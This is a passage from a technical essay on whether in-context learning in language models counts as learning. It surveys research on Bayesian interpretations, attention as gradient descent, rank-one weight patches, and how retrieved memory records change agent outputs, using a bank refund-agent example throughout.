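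Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That seems right if the hypothesis is that those models do exact Bayesian inference. But the failures over long runs are less damaging than they look, because small errors add up. If a model had a 1% chance of going astray at each toss, it would do so at least once in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues also note that errors accumulate, and kept their runs fairly short for that reason. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier and the data were deliberately simple, so the models of late 2026 may depart from Bayesian inference by quite different amounts.

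A departure from Bayes' rule also may not count against learning, since fine-tuning by gradient descent isn't exact Bayesian inference either and is still called learning. But Falck's results do mean we can't conclude that GPT-4 learns by conditioning just because an ideal Bayesian does.

Wurgaft and colleagues think we can't say whether in-context learning is Bayesian without specifying the assumptions. They trained small transformers from scratch on mixtures of tasks. In one task, which is close to the coin example, the model sees a sequence of draws from an urn containing several types of balls and has to predict the next draw. They varied the number of different urns used in training, D, between models.

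They compared each model with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the urn is one of the D urns from training, like the person who believes in the factory with two kinds of coin. The generalizing predictor allows for any mixture of balls. It counts the draws of each type and adds a small constant to each count. When there are two types of ball, this is the "+1" rule for the coin.

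Models trained on few urns mostly behaved like the memorizing predictor, and models trained on many urns like the generalizing one. For numbers of urns in between, the models generalized first and went over to memorizing as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity:

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − extra complexity

Here N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data. The extra complexity comes from representing all those urns. Early in training the complexity term is larger, so the model generalizes. Later the first term overtakes it, though with enough urns this takes an extremely long time. The model's predictions are an average of the two predictors' predictions, weighted according to these odds.

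The account has three adjustable numbers, α, γ and a third inside the complexity term. After these were fitted, it predicted the trained transformers' outputs with a mean rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns and a mean R² of 0.97 on a regression task. The fit is impressive, but the networks were small, the tasks were artificial, and the fit covers only sequences from the tasks used in training.

The work suggests a reason for the failure on new concepts that Xie and colleagues found. A model trained on only five concepts would probably act like the memorizing predictor, which can't represent a sixth. Modern language models train on far more varied material. Experiments with urns aren't enough to establish how these models behave, but the failure need not be a general property of conditioning.

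These experiments also give the opponents some support, because a model's way of learning from its context came from earlier parameter updates. Two models could receive identical draws and reach different conclusions because their weights encoded different priors. So even if conditioning is learning, how well a model does it depends on learning by parameter update.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

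The other argument starts from the opponents' definition, under which learning requires a change in the weights. Reading a context might still count as learning if it has the same effect as such a change.

In a transformer, attention layers carry information from one position in the input to another. Each position i supplies a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, and the position that needs the information supplies a query vector q. The layer adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention leaves that out:

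output = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, noticed that one step of gradient descent can take the same form. Take N examples (x_i, y_i) and a simple model that predicts y as w times x, starting from w = 0. One step on the usual squared-error loss, with step size η, gives w = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_i. For a new input x_q, the trained model then predicts

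w x_q = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

This is linear attention with y_i as the value, x_i as the key and x_q as the query, multiplied by η/N.

For example, suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3. With η = 0.4, the gradient step gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the trained model predicts 6. The attention layer computes the same prediction, 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, without calculating w.

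Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces such layers by training a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems. After a simple rescaling, the layer's weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a version of it that also transforms the inputs. They say their findings are restricted to small transformers and simple regression problems.

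Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the result is weak evidence about real language models. It shows that some set of weights can carry out gradient descent, but not that ordinary training on text produces such weights. Von Oswald's networks were trained only on regression problems laid out as examples.

They also found that the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, to be zero. The real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. The constructed weights also contain the factor η/N, which depends on the number of examples in the context and becomes infinite when there are none.

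Their last objection is that the order of examples affects in-context learning and gradient descent differently. Gradient descent on the average loss over a set of examples gives the same result in any order, but language models often change their answers when the examples in a prompt are rearranged. Xie and colleagues had seen this in their small transformers, whose accuracy varied by 10% to 40% between orderings of the same four examples. Some forms of gradient descent do depend on order because they process examples a few at a time, so Shen and colleagues included these when they measured order sensitivity in LLaMA-7B. They report that in-context learning and gradient descent still responded differently. They regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis for real models, and von Oswald's experiments give no strong reason to disagree.

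### An exact identity: the rank-one patch

Dherin and colleagues found a result that avoids most of these objections, because it doesn't need linear attention, regression examples or specially chosen weights. It concerns the small feedforward network that follows attention in each block of a transformer. This network first multiplies the attention layer's output by a weight matrix W, which is part of θ and stays fixed.

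Write a for the output of the attention layer when the model reads only the task, and a_c for its output when the model reads the context as well. Both are vectors at the same position in the input. The first step is to define the context vector, which is the difference that the context makes:

δ = a_c − a

The second step is to look for a change M to the weight matrix that would have the same effect as the context. The feedforward network receives W a_c when the context is present. Without the context, but with the changed weights, it would receive (W + M) a. Setting the two equal and cancelling W a from both sides leaves the matching equation:

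M a = W δ

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The third step is to choose the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries:

M = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying M by a gives W δ, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. M is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Any other solution is M plus a nonzero matrix whose product with a is zero. The rows of that added matrix are at right angles to a, while the rows of M are all multiples of a, so adding it increases the sum of squares.

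M is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have. Dherin and colleagues call M a token-patch. The patched weights act on any vector at right angles to a exactly as the original weights did.

Real models use vectors with thousands of entries, but the refund case can be worked through with two. Suppose the refund request alone gives a = (2, 1), and the request with the record gives a_c = (3, 3), so δ = (1, 2). Let W have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Then W δ = (5, 2) and ‖a‖² = 5, so the patch M has rows (2, 1) and (0.8, 0.4). The patched matrix W + M has rows (3, 3) and (0.8, 1.4). Multiplying it by a gives (9, 3), and multiplying the original W by a_c also gives (9, 3). The rest of the feedforward network therefore produces the same output in both cases.

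Real transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output around the feedforward network and adds it to the result. The patch to W can't reproduce that part, so Dherin and colleagues add δ to a bias term at the end of the block. With both corrections, the block gives the same output as it would with the context. The next block starts from the same vector, so the procedure can be repeated for each block in a network of any depth.

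In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the layers' outputs with the context and with the patches in its place agreed to about 10⁻⁶. Since the identity is a theorem, this check could only show whether rounding errors build up over ten layers, and they didn't.

Many recent language models have no bias terms to absorb the δ from the skip connection. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) put it in other parameters instead. For Google's Gemma models, they use a set of scaling factors at the end of the block. For Llama and Falcon, they use the last weight matrix of the feedforward network, which receives its own rank-one patch. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their feedforward networks, so they patch the ones in use.

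In one test, a small Gemma 3 model was asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an irritated robot. A copy of the model, patched anew for each token, had to produce the same forecast without seeing the request. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the copy chose the same token as the original every time. In the less precise 16-bit format that companies often use to save memory, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the patch for Gemma involves dividing by numbers that can be very close to zero. A more stable version of the patch restored 100% agreement. Similar tests worked with an image in the context and with a Falcon model.

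### How much the identity proves

The identity rules out the objection that conditioning isn't learning because a context cannot do what a weight change does to a single prediction. For every context, there is a weight change that gives exactly the same output. But the proof only shows how to construct a weight patch from a context, not how to find a text that reproduces an arbitrary weight change. It therefore leaves open whether fine-tuning can teach a model things that no prompt could.

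The identity's generality seriously weakens it as an argument that conditioning is learning. Dherin and colleagues say that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. If an untrained network reads a page of meaningless characters, a rank-one patch reproduces the page's effect. If having such a patch were enough for learning, that network would be learning too. Distinguishing a useful record from gibberish therefore requires some other criterion, such as whether the output improves.

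The link to gradient descent has the same problem. When the model reads a context one token at a time, the patch changes with each token, and Dherin and colleagues show that each change can be written as a step of gradient descent. They also point out that this follows algebraically from adding changes together. Any sequence of matrices W₁, W₂, W₃, … can be written that way. If G is the change from one matrix to the next and h is the step size, a linear loss with gradient −G/h gives a gradient descent step that adds G. For a single weight that goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4, the first loss falls as the weight rises and the second falls as the weight drops. Each loss is chosen to match a change that has already happened, whereas in ordinary training the loss comes first and measures errors on a task.

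Dherin and colleagues offer other evidence that these changes can amount to real learning. For linear attention with suitable weights, they recover von Oswald's result, in which the loss is the squared error on the examples. In a transformer trained on regression, they also compared the patches it would need as it read more examples with the weight changes from fine-tuning it on the same examples. Both reduced the error on new inputs at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions. This is much better evidence than the identity, because the patches and the fine-tuning changes could have turned out to be different. But the network had been trained to do regression from examples, so Shen's doubts about ordinary language models still apply.

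In another experiment, they replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network that had about the same number of parameters. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads its input one step at a time. The identity holds for both designs. With attention, each new example changed the patch less than the one before, as one would expect if the network were settling on an answer, but with the recurrent network the changes never settled down. Dherin and colleagues think this helps to explain why standard recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

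Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that being able to turn a context into weight changes does not imply that a transformer carries out this learning procedure when it runs. The computer multiplies by the original W throughout and never calculates M. To calculate M, one must first run the model with the context to obtain a_c, and by then the model has already produced its answer.

Nothing is stored after the call either. Once the agent has handled the $800 refund, W is unchanged, and the patch exists only if a researcher has worked it out and saved it. Even a saved patch could not replace the record, because the formula for M contains a, which depends on the request. A customer asking for $900 back would need a different patch.

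## Whether one fixed weight change can replace a context

A bank might try to replace its store of records by making the refund record's patch permanent. The patch reproduces the record's effect exactly, but only for the request used to calculate it. It also differs between token positions and between blocks of the network, as Innocenti and Achour showed in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025). When Goldwaser and colleagues patched Gemma token by token, each new set of weights therefore had to reproduce the effect of the prompt and everything the model had written so far.

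Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all requests, so a fixed weight change could replace a customer's record in the context only if the same matrix worked for every customer.

### One matrix for every request

Write a_x and δ_x for the context-free attention output and the context vector of task x. A fixed patch M replaces the context at this layer if

M a_x = W δ_x for every task x.

So a single matrix M has to map each context-free activation a_x to the change that its task requires. Because M is linear, doubling its input doubles its output. Suppose request A has the activation (1, 0) and requires the change (0, 1), while request B has the activation (2, 0) and requires (0, 0.5). Any matrix that is correct for A maps B's activation to (0, 2), so no M works for both.

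Each request still has its own exact patch. Both patches are zero except for the bottom-left entry, which is 1 in A's and 0.25 in B's. Reusing a saved patch can be worse than using none. If the software kept A's patch for request B, the output would overshoot by 1.5, whereas the unpatched model would miss by only 0.5.

The least-squares compromise sets that corner to the value of m that minimises (m − 1)² + (2m − 0.5)², which is 0.4. The second component is then 0.6 too low for request A, which gets (0, 0.4), and 0.3 too high for request B, which gets (0, 0.8).

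Two requests with different minimal patches can still share a common patch. If B's activation were (1, 1) and its required change were still (0, 0.5), the minimal patches would have bottom rows (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), but a matrix with the bottom row (1, −0.5) would serve both requests. A common patch always exists when the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors with 4,000 entries allow up to 4,000 independent activations, so one matrix might fit thousands of past requests exactly and still produce the wrong change for the next one.

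The reason requests need such different changes lies in the attention layer. For a single attention head and a context of one token, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, write the output as a mixture:

a_c = α v + (1 − α) a

Here v is the context token's value vector and α is the share of attention the request gives that token. Subtracting a leaves δ = α(v − a), so the required change is W δ = αWv − αWa. If every request gave the context the same share α, adding the fixed matrix −αW to W and the fixed bias αWv to the output would replace the context exactly for every request.

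In standard attention, the attention weight α depends on how well the request matches the context. A refund record should get a lot of attention when the request is for a refund and little when it is for a new card. This dependence lets a record affect some requests and not others, and it is also why a fixed weight change cannot replace the context.

### A compromise patch, tested

Dherin and colleagues looked for a compromise in the same way. For a given context, they computed the exact patch for each of K calibration queries, then found the single matrix whose effects on those queries best matched the effects of the exact patches, measured by total squared error. They tried this on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, with K between 1 and 100, and tested each matrix on 100 other queries.

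With few calibration queries, the matrix fitted those queries but did badly on new ones. As the number of calibration queries, K, grew, this gap narrowed and the patched model's predictions approached those of the original model given the context.

This is about as easy a case as one could choose. The queries had two coordinates, so 100 of them cover the likely inputs fairly densely. The rule the model had to infer from the context was linear, which suits a linear patch. A large language model would need patches in dozens of layers, and an error in an early layer would change the input to every later layer. Each token of a reply would also count as a new query. The experiment shows that a static patch can generalise to new queries, but it gives little idea of how well one would work in a model that handles refunds.

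### Exact conversion with linear attention

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, found a type of model in which one fixed change does work for every request. The earlier regression example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, shows why. The new input multiplies every term of the layer's sum, so it can come outside the brackets:

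0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) × 3 = 0.2 × 10 × 3 = 6

The 10 depends only on the context, so a layer that stores this number no longer needs the pairs. For the new input 5, it predicts 0.2 × 10 × 5 = 10, the same as with the pairs in context. In a full-sized layer, the stored quantity is a matrix, the sum of each context token's key multiplied by its value. This doesn't work with softmax attention, because the query is inside an exponential and can't be factored out.

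The layer's existing weights cannot hold the stored matrix because they only multiply the input. If the input is all zeros, their output is zero, while the context would still have contributed its 10. Chen and colleagues therefore add a new bias term to each attention layer, which makes the model about 1% larger. The conversion is exact only if the model processes text from left to right, since otherwise the request would change the model's internal representation of the context.

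The experiment used a 12-layer model with linear attention and sequences of letters. Within one sequence, certain letters each have a fixed successor, but the successors differ between sequences, so the model has to read them from the context. The model was right 99.95% of the time with the context and 2.23% of the time without it. After the conversion, it was right 99.95% of the time without the context.

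Most language models use softmax attention, for which Chen and colleagues offer only an approximate conversion. Without a prompt, GPT-2's raw output scores differed from its scores with one by a relative error of 16.56%, and the conversion reduced this to 9.17%. In one example, the prompt stated where Bill Gates was born, and the model had to continue "He is the CEO of". Without the prompt, the converted model wrote "Microsoft" and the original model wrote about a cryptocurrency exchange. Chen and colleagues accept that the approximation may not be good enough for real applications.

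### How much the linear argument excludes

If the feedforward network must receive exactly the input it would have had with the context, the conflict between requests A and B means that no single matrix added to W at one layer can replace the context. This requirement is stricter than necessary. For example, some of these networks set negative numbers to zero, so two inputs that differ only in the size of their negative numbers give the same output.

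Fine-tuning is also much less restricted than this, because it can change the attention weights, the biases and every other layer, and the combined effect need not be linear in a_x. The bank needs only an agent that files both forms for large refunds and otherwise behaves as before, so the vectors don't have to be identical. Nobody would notice if the probability of filing both forms were 0.83 instead of 0.85. Linear algebra doesn't rule out a fine-tuned model that comes this close on the requests customers actually make, but only experiments can show whether training finds one.

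Replacing a whole store is harder than replacing one context, because the retriever supplies the refund record for some requests and not for others. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the patch for the $800 refund had rows (2, 1) and (0.8, 0.4). If that patch stays in place, a card request with the activation (1, 1) gets a change of (3, 1.2). With the store, the retriever would not have supplied the refund record for that request, and no change would have been needed. A weight change that replaces the store has to reproduce the retriever's choices as well as the records' effects.

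### Whether a prompt can replace fine-tuning

Now suppose that the bank has already fine-tuned its model to θ' and wants a text c that would make the original model behave identically:

p_θ(y | x, c) = p_θ'(y | x) for every x

Petrov and colleagues begin with a counting argument. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token request, but only V one-token prompts. If V is 3, there are 27 assignments and 3 prompts. A prompt of n tokens can select at most V^n behaviours, so some assignments need a prompt of at least V tokens, as long as the table of answers itself. For a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, that is the length of a short book. Counting alone doesn't show that a prompt would fail for a simple rule about refunds, which is nothing like an arbitrary table.

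Their main result concerns prefixes. A soft prompt replaces the words of a prompt with vectors that an optimiser chooses freely, and a prefix does the same at every layer of the network. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a prefix can imitate any ordinary or soft prompt in models that read from left to right. In these models, the vectors at the prompt's positions don't depend on the request that follows, so a fixed prefix can reproduce them. A retrieved record placed before the request therefore can't do anything that a prefix can't. The reverse doesn't hold, because an optimiser may find a useful prefix that matches no text.

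A prefix can't change the relative attention that the words of the request give to one another within the same layer, but fine-tuning can change it freely. Suppose one word gives 60% of its attention to a second word, 30% to a third and 10% to a fourth. If a prefix takes half of the attention, these shares fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, and their proportions stay the same.

Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort digits into ascending order, then tried to make it sort them into descending order. It sorted 85% of sequences correctly after full fine-tuning but none with a one-vector prefix. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

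A prefix did much better when the model already had the necessary skill. Another small model was trained on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a suitable prefix, it did the chosen task correctly at least 90% of the time. In a 40-layer model trained on the same tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors reached 93% on sorting the digits and then adding one, a combination the model had not seen in its original training.

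The same method reached only 1% on a counting task, in which the model replaces each number with how often it occurs. The size of the prefix doesn't explain that failure, because in a 4-layer model, an adapter with the same number of trainable parameters reached 92% on this task while the prefix reached 0%.

The theorem holds only within a layer and only for relative attention. A prefix in one layer does affect attention in the next, though in a more limited way than fine-tuning can. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably altered the attention patterns of large language models, and more so as they got longer, yet still performed badly. It therefore attributes the poor performance to something other than fixed attention, which is compatible with the theorem given these limits.

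Petrov and colleagues also note that their theory may not cover prompts that come after the request, because the model's representation of that text depends on the request. Tablan and colleagues' banking agent reads its records after the request. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* described prefixes as "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. The revised abstract uses "potentially less expressive", which fits the evidence better.

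The coin example is a clearer case of fine-tuning that no prompt can imitate. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model pretrained on coins of every possible bias, which predicts like the person with the uniform prior. Suppose the coins now come from the factory with two kinds, where the right prediction after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is 0.50. A prompt made of invented tosses can only add to the model's counts of heads and tails. As real tosses accumulate with 70% heads, they outweigh the invented ones, and the prediction approaches 0.70 whatever the prompt contained.

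In the paper's experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions but still couldn't adapt the model optimally to a mixture of two coins, even though they aren't limited to imitating tosses. Changing the weights is more flexible because it can alter how the model updates on each toss.

### Weights built to be prompted

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any desired accuracy, and that only the prefix has to change from one function to another. This is close to the opposite of what Petrov had set out to prove, which was that prompting has a fundamental limit (*Universal In-context Approximation*, 2025).

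Each vector in the prefix marks a location on the sphere and holds the output wanted there. An input near that location gives the vector most of its attention and so receives roughly that output, while an input between locations receives a blend. The prefix works rather like a store with one record for each kind of request. This is consistent with the 2023 theorem, because the words of the request attend to one another exactly as before and the prefix affects the output only through their attention to it.

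The prefix may have to be extremely long. Petrov and colleagues prove that a certain length is always enough for an error of ε, and this length grows in proportion to

(1/ε)^(10 + 14m + 4m²)

where m is the dimension of the sphere and must be at least 8. For m = 8 the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by 2³⁷⁸, or about 6 × 10¹¹³. Much shorter prefixes may do for most functions, because this is an upper bound, but the theorem doesn't promise one that would fit in a real model's input.

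*Ask, and it shall be given* proves a still more general result, that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Dherin and colleagues cite related work by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) on how transformers with fixed weights can emulate algorithms from their context, including spectral methods, a family of linear algebra techniques.

The universality theorems prove that some set of weights exists for which every function in a large class has a prompt, but the bank would need to know that this is true of the weights it already has. The weights in the 2024 proof are "constructed rather than trained", as Petrov and colleagues put it, and are designed only to look up answers in a prefix. Shen and colleagues raised the same objection to hand-built weights that carry out gradient descent. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether training by gradient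 descent would ever produce universality, and whether models trained on internet text have it. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that even for suitable weights, a proof that a prefix exists doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

The failures depend just as much on the particular weights. A transformer trained only to sort in ascending order is poor evidence of how a language model that has read many lists in both orders will behave. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that prompts can't teach a single-layer transformer certain datasets, some with only two examples, but large models have many layers.

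A large model probably has the skills to follow the refund rule, so a sentence in the context can plausibly do what fine-tuning would do. Translating into a language that the model has never seen is a harder test. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues expected that a model would probably fail at this even with many translated sentences in its context. Petrov later cited an experiment that counts against this prediction. Researchers gave large commercial models parts of the only grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very little written material, and the models came close to human performance at translating it. A follow-up study found that the models had made little use of the book's grammar explanations and had relied on its translated examples, the kind of help that Petrov and colleagues had expected to be insufficient.

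## When a retrieved record changes the model's output

The models that translated Kalamang had parts of the grammar book in their input and made little use of its explanations. Text in the context can go unused, and a stored record can also fail earlier, because the system has to have written it and then has to find it. A record changes the output in the intended way only if four conditions hold, in this order:

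1. The store contains a record that is relevant to the task.
2. The retriever returns that record.
3. The model uses the record when it produces its answer.
4. The record contains something that the model's own answer did not already reflect.

The bank's agent can fail at any of these points. Before the first rejected refund, no record exists. Once one does, a search for "reverse a charge" may miss it. The agent may have the record in its context and still file only one form. If the agent already files both forms 99% of the time, a reminder can barely improve on that. When a condition fails, the output distribution does not move as intended, though it may still move because irrelevant text also changes the input.

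### How far a record moves the odds

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, so an answer at 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. Read the model's probability for an answer as its degree of belief that the answer is right. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the record

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so researchers call this the log-odds form: log new odds = log old odds + log likelihood ratio.

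The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding this record if the answer is right, divided by the probability of finding it if the answer is wrong. Suppose the store contains a lesson saying that the bank requires a second form in 95% of cases where the bank does require one, and in 5% of cases where it doesn't. The ratio is then 19, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into even odds and raises the answer's probability from 5% to 50%. Raising it much higher requires fewer mistaken lessons. If the mistaken lesson turns up in only 0.5% of cases, the ratio is 190, the new odds are 10 to 1, and the probability is about 91%. The record in the earlier refund example, which raised the probability from 0.05 to 0.85, had a ratio of about 108.

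The same record adds less probability to an answer that is already likely. A ratio of 19 raises an answer's probability from 5% to 50%, but from 95% only to 99.7%. A record with a ratio of 1 leaves any probability unchanged.

Suppose the retriever returns the stronger record on only 40% of the tasks where it is relevant. The average probability of the right action over those tasks is 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.05, or about 39%. Making the record ten times stronger (a ratio of 1,900) would raise the average to only 43%. Doubling the retrieval rate to 80% instead would raise it to 74%.

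### Why this is only a model of what a network does

The formula is exact for any coherent joint distribution, meaning one that gives a single consistent probability to every combination of answer and record. Such a distribution can be factored in two ways:

p(y | x) × p(c | x, y) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Dividing this by the same equation for "not y" cancels p(c | x) and leaves the odds formula.

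Bayes' rule relates three probabilities that a language model computes in separate runs on different texts. The model computes p(y | x), the probability of answer y, from the task x alone, and p(y | x, c) from the task with the record c. It computes p(c | x, y) from a text in which the record follows the answer. The network's design does not guarantee that the three will satisfy the rule. If the likelihood ratio is calculated by dividing the new odds by the old, the rule holds by definition. It makes a prediction when the ratio is measured separately or when there are several records. For example, two independent records with a ratio of 19 each should raise an answer's probability from 5% to 95%, while a second copy of the same record should add nothing.

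Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, unless they reason step by step first. An agent with incoherent probabilities can lose money on bets. In the paper's example, an agent assigns 60% to one outcome and 50% to the other, when exactly one of them must happen. Betting at those prices, it would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return 1.00.

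The formula can still describe a model's behaviour well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of it to Llama-3.1-8B as the model read up to 128 examples of answers in the style of a particular persona. For settings left out of the fit, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But they had to let the evidence add up more slowly than Bayes' rule requires for independent examples. They counted N examples as N^(1−α), so if α were 0.5, 100 examples would count as 10.

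Asking a model directly for the ratio is unreliable. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), requests for its log produced inflated numbers that often had the wrong sign, so evidence for an outcome counted against it.

### Failures of retrieval and failures of use

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, investigated where memory systems fail. They asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten conversations of around 600 turns each. They stored the conversations as raw excerpts, as facts extracted by a model, or as a summary of each session. They then searched each store by keywords, by similarity of meaning, or by both, with GPT-5.2 choosing the best of the combined results. Every search returned five records.

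| What the store held | Keywords | Similarity of meaning | Both, with GPT-5.2 choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw excerpts | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Average | 57.1% | 73.4% | 77.2% |

Average accuracy varied by 20 points across search methods, from 57.1% to 77.2%. Yuan and colleagues put the effect of the storage format at 3 to 8 points, although their keyword search results differ by 13 points between formats. Raw excerpts, which need the least processing, were the most accurate format with the two better search methods.

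The study also used a language model to sort the wrong answers by cause. Retrieval failures accounted for 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the setup, and failures to use a relevant record for 4% to 8%. Retrieval failures included cases where the store no longer held the necessary detail, for instance because a summary had dropped it, so this category combines the first two conditions. The 4% to 8% figure slightly understates how often the model fails to use a relevant record, because a question can count as such a failure only if the search returned one. Excluding retrieval failures, failures of use were 6% to 10% of the remaining questions.

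Comparing answers with and without the records supports the same conclusion. With keyword search over extracted facts, only 11% of the returned records were relevant, and the records made no difference to 29% of answers. With the best setup, 29% of the records were relevant, and they made no difference to 7% of answers. When an answer stayed the same, the most likely reason is that the search had found nothing useful.

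This result comes from one model, GPT-5-mini, on one benchmark of questions about private conversations. The model's weights contained no answer to a question about a stranger's plans, so nothing in them conflicted with the record. The bank's agent differs because it already tends to file one form when it doesn't have the record.

### When the record contradicts the model

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. When one false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 gave it 98.4% of the time. In a second version, the model answered first and then saw the false sentence, with its own answer still in the conversation. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, respectively.

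In that second version, well-known facts were harder to overturn, as the log-odds form would predict if training gives them higher initial odds. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false answer for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the most famous. The prompt's instructions had an even larger effect. The models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to answer only from the document, and between 6% and 71% of the time when told to answer from their own knowledge.

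A current model will probably act on a clear record about refunds, but it will act on a mistaken one nearly as readily. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the term "compliance" for cases like this, in which the context determines the answer even though the model would have answered differently without it.

A wrong record can also prevent a correct answer even when the model doesn't repeat the error. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, took questions that two models could answer correctly unaided and supplied a context containing a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, yet Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. Llama gave a wrong answer to only about 20% of these questions and declined to answer most of them.

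Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed policy on trusting the context can be right everywhere. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, an agent that always follows the retrieved records scores 2π − 1 on average, where π is the share of records that are right. That is 0.8 when 90% are right and −0.4 when 30% are. An agent that always refuses scores 0, which is worse in the first case and better in the second. The score of any fixed policy is a straight line in π, while the best possible score at each π forms a convex curve that no single line can match everywhere.

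Nor can we tell whether the model or the retrieved text is right from how much they disagree. For wrong contexts, they measured how far the text moved Llama's output distribution, on a scale where 0 means the distributions with and without the text are identical. The average was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't. Someone therefore has to supply π from outside, perhaps by checking a sample of the store by hand. Their system takes π as a setting. It also has the model write down what it knows about the retrieved facts before answering, and attaches a confidence to each note. On the questions above, this raised accuracy with wrong contexts from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama.

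### Wording, length and other records

By the log-odds formula, a paragraph about plant cells should not affect the answer to a question about Poland's capital, because the paragraph is equally probable whatever that capital is, which makes its likelihood ratio 1. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports tests in which such a paragraph was inserted between a false statement about a capital and a question about the same capital. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 128 tokens of the paragraph raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, the inserted text lowered that share, by up to 39 percentage points.

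They tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to give the memorised capital more often, though model families differed a great deal. Rephrasing the question could change how often a model gave the memorised capital by as much as 95 points, and moving the false statement elsewhere in the text could change the outcome by tens of points. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-total compliance that Jeripity Venkata found, but these models were smaller, and capitals are more famous than most film directors. Neither experiment gives a rate that a bank could apply to its own agent.

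A longer prompt can reduce a model's accuracy even when the model can still retrieve the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens each with irrelevant essays. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of them word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they used blank space as the filler, and when they put the evidence immediately before the question. The effect varied by model and task. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school-level maths problems and 1 on the multiple-choice set, Gemini gained 6 on the maths, and Claude 3.5 lost 68 on the multiple-choice set. These models are now old, but the paper's remedy is easy to try on a new one. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a short prompt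 containing only the recitation and the question.

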